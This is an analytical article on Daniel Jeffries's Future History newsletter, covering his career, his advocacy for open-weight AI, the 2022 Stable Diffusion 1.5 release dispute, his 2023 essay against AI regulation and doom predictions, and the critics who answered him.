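# Daniel Jeffries's Future History newsletter: its themes and most-discussed essays

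## Daniel Jeffries and his newsletter

Future History is a newsletter about technology and society that the writer and technologist Daniel Jeffries has published since 2022. It runs on Substack, a platform writers use to email essays to subscribers and post them on the web. Its most publicly debated essays are about artificial intelligence. Jeffries wants powerful AI models to stay free for anyone to download. He rejects predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, and he opposes laws that would regulate AI broadly. In more recent essays, he also describes how he writes and programs with AI.

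### Career

Jeffries draws much of his evidence from his own working life, especially his years with Linux, the operating system whose code anyone may read and change. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* (2023), he writes that he began working with Linux in 1998, when recruiters told him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. He later joined Red Hat, a company that built its business on Linux, when it had only about 1,400 employees. There he pitched Linux to older system administrators, who told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. Linux went on to run most of the world's servers. Jeffries thinks AI companies are repeating the administrators' argument when they say today that powerful models are safe only in their own hands.

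By 2020 he was chief technology evangelist at Pachyderm, which made software for managing data used in machine learning. A technology evangelist promotes a product to developers, largely through talks and articles. Hewlett Packard Enterprise later bought the company, according to *Bio Joey Zwicker*, EventsAir's profile of a Pachyderm co-founder.

Jeffries also helped to start the AI Infrastructure Alliance, a non-profit industry body that promotes common standards so that AI tools from different companies work together. An event listing on Meetup names him as its founder, while EventsAir lists Zwicker as one of its creators, so they probably share the credit. The same Meetup listing says Jeffries founded Practical AI Ethics and announces his talk on how businesses can use AI more responsibly. Before his later attacks on AI fear, then, he had already worked on the narrower question of how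 companies should handle AI's ordinary risks.

His best-known job was at Stability AI, the company that promoted Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Anyone could download the model from August 2022, and it became the most prominent openly released image model of its time. Some sources give Jeffries's title at Stability as chief intelligence officer and others as CIO, which usually stands for chief information officer. TWIML AI's *Dan Jeffries*, a biography from a podcast company that covers machine learning, has "Chief Intelligence Officer" in its heading and "CIO" in its text. Jeffries uses "Chief Intelligence Officer" in a first-person profile on Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*, which suggests that CIO was short for that title.

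He has since left Stability and is now chief executive of Kentauros AI, which he founded. His contributor page at Freethink, an online magazine about technology and progress, also lists him as managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance.

### From Medium to Substack

Before Future History, Jeffries wrote mainly on Medium, a general blogging platform. According to his biographies, he gained more than 50,000 followers there and more than 5 million readers in all. TWIML AI's *Daniel Jeffries*, a later version of the podcast company's biography of him, places those figures beside a "rapidly growing following on Substack", so a reader could easily mistake them for the newsletter's audience.

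Hacker Noon (2020), a technology site, printed the figure of 5 million readers when it interviewed Jeffries about two years before his newsletter began. The figure has stayed at "more than 5 million" through at least two changes of job. A biography from the conference Rise of AI attributes it to a tutorial series called "Learning AI If You Suck at Math" and two essays on cryptocurrency. Jeffries plainly had a large audience before 2022, but it had come for tutorials and cryptocurrency. Because the figure comes from his own publicity and reflects that earlier audience, it doesn't show how many people read his essays on AI policy.

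The newsletter's tagline is "The future, the past, technology and the meaning of life", and its essays cover nearly that range. Jeffries told Hacker Noon in 2020 that he wrote technology and futurist articles, science fiction and self-help, and the essays contain elements of all of these. He may open with an imagined future, move to the history of an industry, and finish with advice on living with risk. *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* is several thousand words long and discusses the Linux wars, car accidents, a video game and the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Jeffries addresses the reader directly throughout and ends with a call to action.

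Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists *Future History* as "freemium", with some content free and some for paying subscribers. It gives the newsletter's frequency as monthly and lists 149 issues in about four years. Jeffries has also written a series for Freethink called "Clear Windows". Freethink presents it as an alternative to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, one that shows the promise of new technology without hiding its realistic downsides.

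### A commercial interest in openness

Jeffries has earned his living from openly released technology, and he argues for policies that would protect it. Red Hat made money from Linux by selling services around free code, and Stability AI planned something similar. In an August 2022 interview in the Taipei Times (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, objected to leaving control of AI models to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He said the company would give its model away and make money by charging for special access to the system and selling licences to generate famous characters.

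Free release was thus part of the business plan as well as a principle. The more people built on Stable Diffusion, the larger the market for paid services around it. A law against releasing powerful models would have undermined that plan, so the company lobbied for open release. In a statement to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) described open release as a way to "promote access for all" and let developers adapt a model to new uses. Ben Brooks, who represented the company on public policy, argued in a statement to the US Senate that open models make AI more transparent.

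Jeffries's current position gives him a similar stake. A small AI company gains when others release strong models that it can build on without paying a competitor for access, and when the law does not require licences and audits that only a large company can absorb. The AI Infrastructure Alliance is an association of companies that would have to comply with such rules.

Jeffries's financial interest is a reason to check his factual claims closely, and it may explain why he dwells on some drawbacks and passes over others, but it doesn't refute his argument for open release, which depends on its premises and not on who makes it. There is also some evidence that his conviction came before his financial interest. Long before he had any stake in AI models, he was promoting Linux at a time when, by his own account, most of the industry thought it had no future.

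The same standard has to apply to his opponents. Jeffries often accuses the large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established companies from competitors. But a company's profit from a licensing law does not by itself show that the law is bad, just as Jeffries's profit from open release does not show that open release is bad. Either interest is a reason to scrutinize the argument, but critics still have to answer it.

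### Five recurring themes

The essays return to five subjects, and several often appear in the same piece.

- **Open source.** Jeffries holds that AI models should be as freely available as Linux, because open access spreads power, speeds up invention and lets more people find and fix faults.
- **Opposition to AI doom.** "AI doom" is the prediction that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity, and Jeffries dismisses it as speculation whose probability estimates rest on nothing but feeling.
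- **Regulation.** He accepts strict rules for particular dangerous uses, such as self-driving cars, but opposes licensing AI developers or placing many unlike products in one "high risk" category.
- **Techno-optimism.** This is the view that new technology is the main source of human welfare and that slowing it usually costs more than it saves, a case that he compresses into the title of a Freethink essay, "Technophobia has a body count".
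- **Practical AI.** In essays such as "AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code" he reports from his own work on what AI tools do well and what they leave to the person using them.

The first four support one another. If AI is mostly beneficial and the catastrophe is imaginary, then restrictions do much harm and little good, and restrictions on open models do the most harm because they leave the technology with a few companies. But a reader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is real, even if small, can accept everything Jeffries writes about Linux and still reject his conclusion, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. The practical essays are somewhat separate from this argument, since his observations about programming with AI could be right whatever one thinks of the policy.

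### Open source and open weights

Jeffries usually calls any model that people can download "open source". Many programmers use the term more strictly, and the difference matters for his central comparison between AI and Linux.

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine language that a computer runs. A company can sell the machine-language version and keep the source code secret, so customers can use the program but cannot easily see how it works or change it. In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman began a movement against this practice. The investor David Siegel (2026), writing in *Fortune*, recalls arguing with Stallman on and off for about two years before Stallman won him over. As Siegel tells it, the principle was that people should be able to study, change, improve and share the software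 they use. Stallman wrote a compiler, GCC, on those terms, and thousands of others contributed to it. Siegel draws on that history in the debate over AI, as Jeffries did three years earlier.

To make an AI model, developers instead write a training program and run it over a large body of data, such as text or captioned images. The program adjusts a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so a user needs only them and a modest amount of code to run the finished model.

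"Open weights" means that the developer has released this list of numbers. Anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own machine without asking permission, train it further on new examples, or remove a filter that the developer added. They cannot repeat the original training with the weights alone, or tell from them which data was used. Open source AI in the strict sense therefore includes the training code and data as well. Its licence must also let people use it for any purpose, as the standard definition of open source software requires.

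Stable Diffusion was very open, but it was not open source in the strict sense. Anyone could download its weights. The research and code behind it were public too, as the chief executive of Runway, which had helped develop the model, pointed out in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion that julien-c opened on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2022. The licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, gave users a permanent, free and worldwide right to reproduce, modify and distribute the model, but it limited what they could do with it. *Stable Safety*, Stability AI's statement of its safety commitments, describes an "ethical use license" for the company's most capable models that forbids unlawful or exploitative uses. Linux has no such condition. Jeffries nonetheless refers to "the open source Stable Diffusion model" in his 2023 essay.

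His looser usage does little harm to his argument that a student or a small company should be able to build on a powerful model without a gatekeeper, because the weights are most of what they need. His comparison with Linux is weaker support for his other argument, that open systems are safer because many people can inspect them. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading a line of Linux code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Researchers who have the weights can still run experiments on the model's inner workings that a company's paid service would not permit.

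### Which essays count as most-discussed

Public responses that anyone can still read, and counts of reactions such as likes and comments, can show which essays readers discussed most.

Readers' written responses show what they objected to and what they believed was at stake, which engagement counts do not. Examples include the Hugging Face discussion, in which users shared and argued over an article that was probably by Jeffries, and a comment under the 2023 essay from a reader who asked whether he was defending open weights or "actual true open source". Reletter prints two unlabelled numbers beside each recent issue of Future History, presumably likes and comments.

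Both measures are biased. An essay published in the middle of a news story will attract arguments about the story itself, while readers who simply agreed with an essay may not have responded. Reaction counts depend on how many subscribers the newsletter had at the time, so they are a poor way to compare an essay from 2022 with one from 2025. No popularity ranking of the whole archive was available, so this selection may omit essays with more reactions. The essays from 2022 and 2023 were included because people responded to them publicly. The later ones were included mostly for their reaction counts, which are weaker evidence of discussion.

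## The 2022 essay on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the dispute around it

In October 2022 Jeffries, then an executive at Stability AI, published *Why the Future of Open Source AI is So Much Bigger Than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Why It Matters to You*. In it he defended the company for holding back a model that users had been expecting for weeks. He argued that open source AI must make concessions to its critics to survive, which may surprise readers of his later essays. The dispute began with the first release of Stable Diffusion two months earlier.

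### The August release and Eshoo's letter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. OpenAI had released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, in April, but kept it on its own servers. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported filtering sexual images out of the training data, blocking requests for explicit content or named celebrities, checking the finished pictures and suspending suspicious users. Nobody could supervise Stable Diffusion in that way once people had their own copies. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in September that the model could run at home on relatively cheap hardware.

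As precautions, Stability attached a licence and a user agreement, ran a beta test, and supplied a filter that blocked sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues judge that none of these was a substantial barrier. Users could switch off the filter, and the company could hardly enforce a licence against someone working alone on a home computer. The developers had also trained the model on loosely curated images from the web, including pornography and some child sexual abuse material, so the model itself could make sexual images once the filter was off.

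On 22 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She asked them to use any power they had, including export controls, against "this and similar unsafe releases", and to tell her what further powers they might need. Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' public statements, has the full text of her letter.

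Eshoo cited images of violently beaten Asian women posted in online chat rooms, and threads of generated pornography on the message board 4chan, some of it showing real people. She also quoted Stability's founder, Mostaque. He had told users who wanted to make offensive images to do it "on your own GPUs", meaning the graphics chips in their own computers, and then told them which chips would work. She concluded that Stability "knew or should have known" what would happen.

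Her gravest charge was an inference in September 2022, as she had no documented case. She thought it "both plausible and probable" that people had already made sexual images of children, and added that nobody could know how many had, because they would have done it in private. Later reports showed that she was right to worry.

Eshoo, who compared AI models to nuclear materials, wanted officials to consider restricting the export of "unsafe" models, as the US government already does for technical data with both peaceful and dangerous uses. A developer who posts a file for anyone to download cannot choose which countries receive it, so export controls would in practice have ended the open release of any model they covered. Eshoo praised Stability's aim of widening access to AI but preferred to pursue it through a national research cloud, a shared pool of computing power for researchers.

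Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, replied on 10 October in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that the law should punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool and not restrict the tool itself, unless its maker built it to do harm. Nobody holds Photoshop responsible for what people make with it. He added that outsiders had already used Stability's code to rebuild many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. His principle works well when the police can find the culprit, but Eshoo doubted that they could. Khurana acknowledged real questions about enforcement and hoped better detection software would resolve them.

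### Runway's release and the takedown request

Each version in the 1.x series came from further training of an earlier one, so version 1.5 improved on the public 1.4 model but kept the same design. Stability had promised version 1.5 but delayed it. In October, Runway itself, the model's co-developer, put it on Hugging Face.

Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down. Julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, announced the request in a public thread on the model's page and said Stability had called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had made. It flagged the model as disputed, left it available while waiting for a formal legal request, and invited both sides to explain themselves in the thread.

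Runway's chief executive wrote that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, had developed Stable Diffusion, that the model had an open licence, and that there had been no breach of intellectual property. He also thanked Stability for its "compute donation", describing the company only as a supplier of computer time. Soon afterwards, a commenter passed on word from Mostaque that Stability had withdrawn the request. Stability's legal team confirmed this to Hugging Face, which removed the warning and closed the discussion.

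Neither company published an agreement that would settle who was right. One commenter argued that the licence made a leak impossible, since the right to share the model also covers anything derived from it. But permission to share a copy does not oblige anyone to publish a new version, and a separate contract could still have required Runway to wait. Another commenter suggested that Runway had broken such an agreement but offered no evidence that one existed. Stability's quick retreat suggests that its claim was weak or that it feared the publicity, and one of the better-informed commenters suspected both.

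The dispute over credit lasted longer. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) relays an interview that Björn Ommer, the professor who led the original research, gave to *Forbes*. Ommer said that, as far as he knew, Stability was unaware of the model when his group created it and "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that his company had repeatedly described itself in public as a collaborator alongside Ommer's group and Runway. In a 2024 policy submission, Stability AI stated that Runway had released version 1.5 and that Stability had taken over exclusive development only from version 2.0. Stability had once claimed version 1.5 as its property, but by then it had good reason to keep its distance because researchers had linked the model to child abuse imagery.

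### Jeffries's explanation

Jeffries gave Stability's side of the dispute in his essay. He wrote that the company had delayed version 1.5 because regulators and members of the public had asked it to do more to stop people from using the model illegally or to hurt others. He denied that Stability was abandoning open source. The company planned to form an open source committee to settle matters such as the policy on sexual content and the rules for releasing models. It also planned to offer a $200,000 prize for software that detects deepfakes, or realistic fake images or videos of real people. Jeffries warned that if developers ignored their critics, open source AI might end because nobody would be allowed to release powerful models.

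The essay's argument rests mostly on that last prediction. Jeffries was betting that a short delay would secure the freedom to release models later. He had some reason to take the threat seriously. Eshoo had asked for export controls in September, and on 18 October she sent the same two offices another letter, this time about AI and biosecurity, according to DataGuidance's *USA* bulletin. But two letters from one representative are weak evidence that a rule was close. A company may also invite regulation by conceding that its critics have a point.

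Later events do not show which of these views was right. The US government did not ban open models after Runway's release, and Stability released several more. But Stability also removed sexual content from the training data of its next version, so nobody can tell how the government would have reacted if the company had made no concessions.

The deepfake prize was a poor match for the harm Eshoo had described. Detection helps when a forged photograph might mislead voters or a newspaper, but it does much less for someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of them, because the picture is humiliating even if everybody knows it is fake. The committee could have dealt with that problem at its source by deciding what went into the training data.

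Stability's plan to sell access to its models also gave it a commercial reason to hold back free copies. Jeffries's account may well be accurate, but it was also the one most flattering to his employer. A year later he had dropped the conciliatory tone and was writing that those who wanted to restrict open models "must be stopped".

### The replies on Hugging Face

Commenters in the Hugging Face thread soon urged one another to read an article about the affair. None of them named its author, but it was almost certainly Jeffries's essay, which fits both what they said about the article and when they said it. One commenter treated it as Stability's official position, and the first to react concluded from it that Eshoo was behind the delay. They were discussing it while people still spoke of Runway's release as that day's news.

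Some readers accepted the explanation. One blamed Eshoo for the whole episode and no longer planned to vote for her. Another went further than Jeffries and wrote that Runway might have destroyed any chance of open source AI by releasing the model while Congress was paying attention. Others objected that most of the world is not subject to American law. Those who replied said that other governments would copy whatever Congress did and that the code's owners lived in the United States, although one of the two lead developers named by Runway had worked in Munich.

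The most persistent critic thought restriction was futile because version 1.4 was already public and people had quickly learned to turn off its filter. The critic predicted that if Stability made later versions unable to produce sexual images, fewer people would upgrade, and artists who paint nudes would lose a legitimate use. The critic thought it made more sense to detect illegal images and prosecute the people who made them. Several others argued that a model trained without images of naked bodies would struggle to draw clothed ones, much as an art student who had never seen a naked body would.

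One commenter called the article meaningless and asked whether Adobe should have to build deepfake detection into Photoshop. Somebody replied that Photoshop already refuses to open pictures of banknotes. This was a good answer to the idea that any limit on a general tool is absurd, since most users had evidently never noticed this one. But such limits are harder to impose on open models. Adobe can block banknotes because it controls Photoshop's code, and another commenter thought that most open source image editors had no such block.

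The attempt to bring Stable Diffusion under corporate control was also criticized as regulatory capture. Jeffries made much the same charge in 2023, when he was on the other side of the quarrel.

More commenters favoured Runway than Stability, but they had chosen to comment on the page where Runway was giving away the model they wanted. Their views are therefore weak evidence of what Stable Diffusion's users thought, and no evidence of what the public thought. The critic who called restriction futile posted repeatedly, and others quoted the same long comment in full, which makes the view look more common among the commenters than it was. No one in the thread identified themselves as the subject of a fake image. The thread is useful as a record of arguments. It shows that the essay reached some of the users it was meant to persuade, and that a reader could accept Jeffries's explanation for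 the delay and still think the delay pointless.

### Whether restriction was futile

The prediction about upgrades came true within weeks. In November, Stability released version 2.0, after removing sexual content from its training data. Meyer (2022) covered the release for *Fortune* in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. Version 2.0 was technically better, but many users considered it a step back, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* explains. They could keep using 1.5 because Runway had released it.

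By then people had also built a great deal around the 1.x models. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth had made it possible to teach an image model a particular person's face from three to five photographs. According to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, programmers produced an open source version in 12 days and cut its system requirements by 79% over the next 25 days. Kamachee and colleagues write that early abuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but the technique made anyone with a few pictures on social media a potential target.

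They also say that the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation received 4,700 involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those totals cover every kind of AI-related exploitation, including written guides to grooming, so they do not measure the effect of Stable Diffusion.

The commenters were probably right about the delay. Version 1.4 was already public and DreamBooth was spreading, so delaying 1.5 could have prevented little unless Stability had used the time to retrain the model on cleaner data. The developers had made the most important choice, what to train on, before August.

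Kamachee and colleagues argue that restrictions still reduce harm even when determined people can get past them, because many others will not make the effort. Researchers got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. DALL-E 2 was a closed service, so it is better evidence about closed models than about carefully released open ones.

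Their survey of open video models is more relevant. On Civitai, a site for sharing modified models, and an archive of it, the Wan 2.x family accounted for 41% of search results for non-sexual models and 62% for sexual ones. For Mochi 1, another open model, the shares were about 14% and under 1%. Differences in quality or popularity may explain part of that gap, but open models do not all attract the same misuse.

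Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for almost two years. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) identifies it as particularly implicated in the production of child abuse images. Fortune reported in December 2023 that the Stanford researcher David Thiel was urging reputable platforms to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion for download. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it in August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The removal would make the model harder for new users to get, but Runway could not delete existing copies.

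## The 2023 essay in defence of open source AI and its critics

A year after defending Stability's delay, Jeffries published *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He no longer asked open source developers to make concessions, and wrote that a loose alliance wanted to outlaw powerful downloadable models. It included AI companies that wanted the government to license model makers, people who expect AI to exterminate humanity, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good.

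Jeffries's Photoshop example shows how far his position had moved. A year earlier, a Hugging Face commenter had cited the program to argue against him. In the 2023 essay, Jeffries himself argued that nobody bans Photoshop just because it can put a celebrity's head on a naked body. He did not mention his earlier view or explain why he had changed it.

### The Linux precedent

Jeffries recalls that in the 1990s and early 2000s Microsoft's leaders called Linux "communism" and "cancer". Microsoft now runs most of its Azure cloud business on Linux. He says open source underlies 90% of the world's software and thinks Microsoft would have wrecked its future revenue if it had defeated Linux. OpenAI also depends on open work. It built ChatGPT on the Transformer, a model design that Google researchers published, and trained it with open source software.

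This history is a good reason to distrust established companies when they warn that a free competitor is dangerous, but it is a poor guide to whether open source AI will be safe. A flaw in Linux mostly endangers the people who run Linux, so they want the fix and install it. Someone who uses an image model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate doesn't want a fixed version. Nobody can recall published source code or a released model, but this matters less with ordinary software because most users update willingly.

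Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that putting an AI model to use takes computing power, further training and continuing oversight, which only a few organisations can supply. They want public institutions to provide these alongside open release. If they are right, a free download does less to equalise opportunity than Jeffries hopes.

A harsher objection came from nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture, where a subscriber signing as lynx (2023) answered the essay almost line by line on 8 November 2023. Lynx thought Jeffries had mistaken winning for being good, and compared this to calling Caesar and Napoleon good men because they won wars. Jeffries counts Android phones among open source's successes because they contain Linux. Lynx replied that Google had wrapped the free code in a thin proprietary layer and used it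 for surveillance, and that half of lynx's own devices would not accept a different operating system. This fairly answers the idea that open code keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. But lynx's complaint is about the parts of the phone that Google keeps closed, so Jeffries could reply that phones need more openness.

Siegel uses the precedent more cautiously. He argues that AI methods are still far from settled, so closing the field now would cut off shared knowledge when it matters most. His argument holds up better against these objections because he makes no promise about safety.

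### Security through many inspectors

Jeffries also argues that openness makes technology more secure. Governments protect their secrets with published encryption methods, because the more mathematicians study a method, the sooner someone finds its flaws. He calls keeping the method secret "security through obscurity" and considers it almost worthless without other layers of protection. He adds that open source researchers lead the work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model.

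The comparison with encryption overlooks the role of secret keys. An encryption method can be public because its security depends on a key that each user keeps secret, and a downloaded model has no equivalent. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, make this one of their two main concerns about advanced open models. The other is that nobody can recall a model once it is released. Outside researchers may well find a fault in an open model, but they can't repair the copies that other people already have.

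In the comments, a reader asked whether Jeffries meant open weights or true open source. The reader compared a set of weights to a free compiler that comes only in machine language, which people can use but cannot build from scratch, and pointed out that Meta's Llama models had open weights but no open source licence. No reply from Jeffries appears in the comments.

Researchers could find child abuse images in the data behind Stable Diffusion because the dataset was public, which supports Jeffries's case for inspection. His security argument is therefore strongest for fully open projects and weaker for the many models that he calls open source but whose developers do not release the training data.

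### No permanent gatekeeper

Jeffries distrusts any company or agency that offers to guard AI for everyone else. His example is Equifax, one of three companies that hold US credit records. It leaked the personal information of about half the country, he writes, and still handles Americans' data. Even an honest institution may not stay honest, because its staff retire, quit or get replaced by people who don't share its purpose. He also expects secrecy to fail, since thieves have broken into nearly every large organisation.

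The point about theft proves less than he thinks. Theft of a closed model is at worst similar to publishing it, so the risk of theft makes secrecy less valuable but not worthless. His Equifax example also illustrates a danger of releasing models. The breach did lasting damage because nobody could get the data back, and the same is true of released weights.

His argument about power is stronger, because it holds even if the gatekeeper is competent. Others were making it at the time. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI education group fast.ai, warned that centralising power in the name of safety could undo gains made since the Enlightenment.

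Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI, applies the argument to dissidents in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a closed service sends every question to a company, whose records a government can demand or a spy can steal. If the model runs on the dissident's own computer, the questions stay there. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need. Even so, a closed company's promise of good behaviour could not fully replace the privacy of a local model.

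### Finding faults in use

Jeffries thinks no laboratory can foresee how people will misuse a technology, so developers have to release it and learn. When OpenAI put ChatGPT online, people posted its mistakes, which made them the company's unpaid testers. He quotes a *Fortune* interview in which OpenAI described its early fears about GPT-3, an older language model. The company had worried most about political disinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. It also had not foreseen good uses of its models, such as writing programs.

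These are good reasons to give the public access to AI, but Jeffries is defending open release with evidence from closed services, ChatGPT and GPT-3. OpenAI could see what people did with them, change the models on its own servers and give every user the new version at once. The developer of a downloadable model often can't see how people use it, and can't change their copies.

Lynx doubted the spam example for another reason, theorizing that enthusiasts adopt a new technology first, then pornographers, then spammers, and finally political manipulators, because their work takes the most skill. Lynx offered no data for this sequence, but was right to caution that the first abuses to appear may not be the worst. Developers can also learn by trial only from mistakes they survive, which would include a flood of spam but not the kind of catastrophe that Jeffries's opponents fear.

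### The probability of catastrophe

Jeffries spends much of the essay on that fear. He attributes a 95% estimate of human extinction to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. But the words he quotes only describe a debate over whether the chance is nearer 20% or 95%. He writes that both numbers come from "absolutely nothing more than a feeling", since no statistical model produces them.

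Jeffries is right that nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from AI the way an insurer calculates the chance of a car crash, because there are no past cases to count. But if the evidence can't support an estimate of 95%, it can't support one close to zero either, and his argument depends on a low estimate. He calls AI "a risk worth taking", which requires some belief about how large the risk is, since a high enough risk would outweigh any given benefit.

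His own example shows roughly where that level lies. He writes that human drivers kill 1.35 million people a year and that AI could cut the toll to a half or a quarter. Cutting it to a quarter would save about 1 million lives a year. Now suppose that the same AI had some yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved when

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or 0.0125% a year.

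That break-even chance is one in 8,000, and if the risk is any higher, safer roads alone would not justify it. AI could bring many other benefits, and Jeffries expects it to transform medicine. If it saved 10 million lives a year in total, the break-even chance would rise to 0.125%, or one in 800. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would lower it again. Someone can therefore reject both the 95% and 20% estimates and still have good reason to worry, though this calculation doesn't establish how large the danger is.

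The example is also weak because driving software is not the kind of AI that most people fear will wipe out humanity. A country could regulate it separately from the most capable general models, and so have safer roads without accepting the larger danger. This partly helps Jeffries, because it makes the warnings less of a threat to the benefits he lists, but it also means that those benefits are not a reason to leave every model unrestricted.

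His other comparisons involve risks that people choose for themselves. He writes that Americans have a 1 in 93 chance of dying in a car accident and still get into their cars. People also risk rejection in love and failure in business. But a catastrophe would kill people who had never agreed to the risk. Lynx's counterexample was carbon dioxide, because industrial countries took the short-term gains from burning fuel and everyone now lives with the consequences.

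Jeffries barely discusses why anyone expects a catastrophe. He summarises the case in one sentence, saying that intelligence and being nice don't always go together, then refuses to debate it and compares its supporters to a cult. He says they are caught in the Münchhausen trilemma, a philosophical problem about justifying any belief. Each reason needs a further reason, so the chain must go on forever, loop back on itself or stop at something unproved. But the trilemma applies to every belief, including that openness makes AI safer. Lynx made much the same reply, calling undisputed faith in open source as questionable as opposition to AI.

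### Regulation and the EU AI Act

Jeffries would regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than the models themselves. He thinks the makers of self-driving cars, for example, should meet higher standards of risk assessment and be able to explain more of what their systems do. The fast.ai essay also favoured regulating high-risk applications, and cited the EU's proposed AI Act as a way to do it.

Jeffries saw the EU's AI Act as a warning, and complained that it classed social media algorithms as "high risk", alongside self-driving cars. He was right about one version of the Act, which was still a draft in October 2023. That June, the European Parliament had voted to add the recommendation systems of platforms with more than 45 million users to the high-risk list, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*.

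The final law dropped the idea. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers areas such as biometrics, education, hiring and law enforcement, but not social media recommendations, although it does cover systems meant to sway votes. The Act also leaves self-driving cars largely to the EU's separate vehicle rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, the duties for listed systems begin on 2 December 2027.

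Jeffries also wrote that the Act was "still not properly supporting open source AI". The final text, available in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), partly addresses this criticism. It exempts AI systems under free and open source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots and deepfake generators are. Developers of open general-purpose models can skip much of the technical paperwork if they publish the weights and describe the model's design. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

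The exemption from paperwork does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". As adopted, the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Legislators thus accepted much of Jeffries's case for ordinary open models but rejected it for the most powerful ones, whose developers have duties however the model is used.

Some critics think even this is too generous. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that copyright infringement and privacy violations do not become acceptable because a developer gives the result away. He would protect only genuine non-commercial research, under strict conditions. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases some of the most open models, so he hardly fits Jeffries's description of open source's opponents as outsiders.

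### The replies on nettime

Jeremy Malcolm (2023), the first to reply on nettime, called the essay "very important" on 31 October but thought it left out one of the biggest obstacles to open source AI, the disgust people feel at sexualised images of children. He wrote that 50 US attorneys general and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, had called for bans on open source AI for that reason.

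Malcolm meant to help, but he had found the largest gap in the essay. A year earlier, Jeffries had treated complaints about abusive images as a threat to open source AI's survival. In 2023 he answered them with one line about Photoshop and another about kitchen knives, and focused on the people predicting extinction. They were easier to argue against because the catastrophe they predicted had not happened, while abusive images already existed.

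Lynx does not fit the essay's division between supporters of openness and people who fear AI. Lynx found it ridiculous to say that AI could end the world when environmental destruction was already ending it. Lynx also wanted to regulate data collection and outlaw proprietary software wherever it handled private messages or photographs. Some of these positions are as sweeping as anything in the essay, and Lynx offered no evidence for the claim that open source had not made the world safer.

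Brian Holmes welcomed the rebuttal in a message that Cubitt (2023) included beneath a later reply. Holmes had run open source mapping systems for years and did not regret it, but he thought the movement had depended on ordinary people learning to program, which never happened. People who can't program are free to inspect the code, but they have to rely on the few who can understand it.

Jeffries seems never to have replied. Another subscriber had apparently forwarded his essay to the list, and he may not have known about the discussion. By 12 November Sean Cubitt was attributing lynx's remarks on scientific consensus to "Daniel", and the subscribers had moved on to discussing the nature of facts.

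### The open weights debate in 2026

Jeffries warned in 2023 that big companies wanted to make open source AI illegal, but three years later many of the biggest were defending it. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opens with the same history of open source that Jeffries had used. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 company signatories and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. OpenAI signed later.

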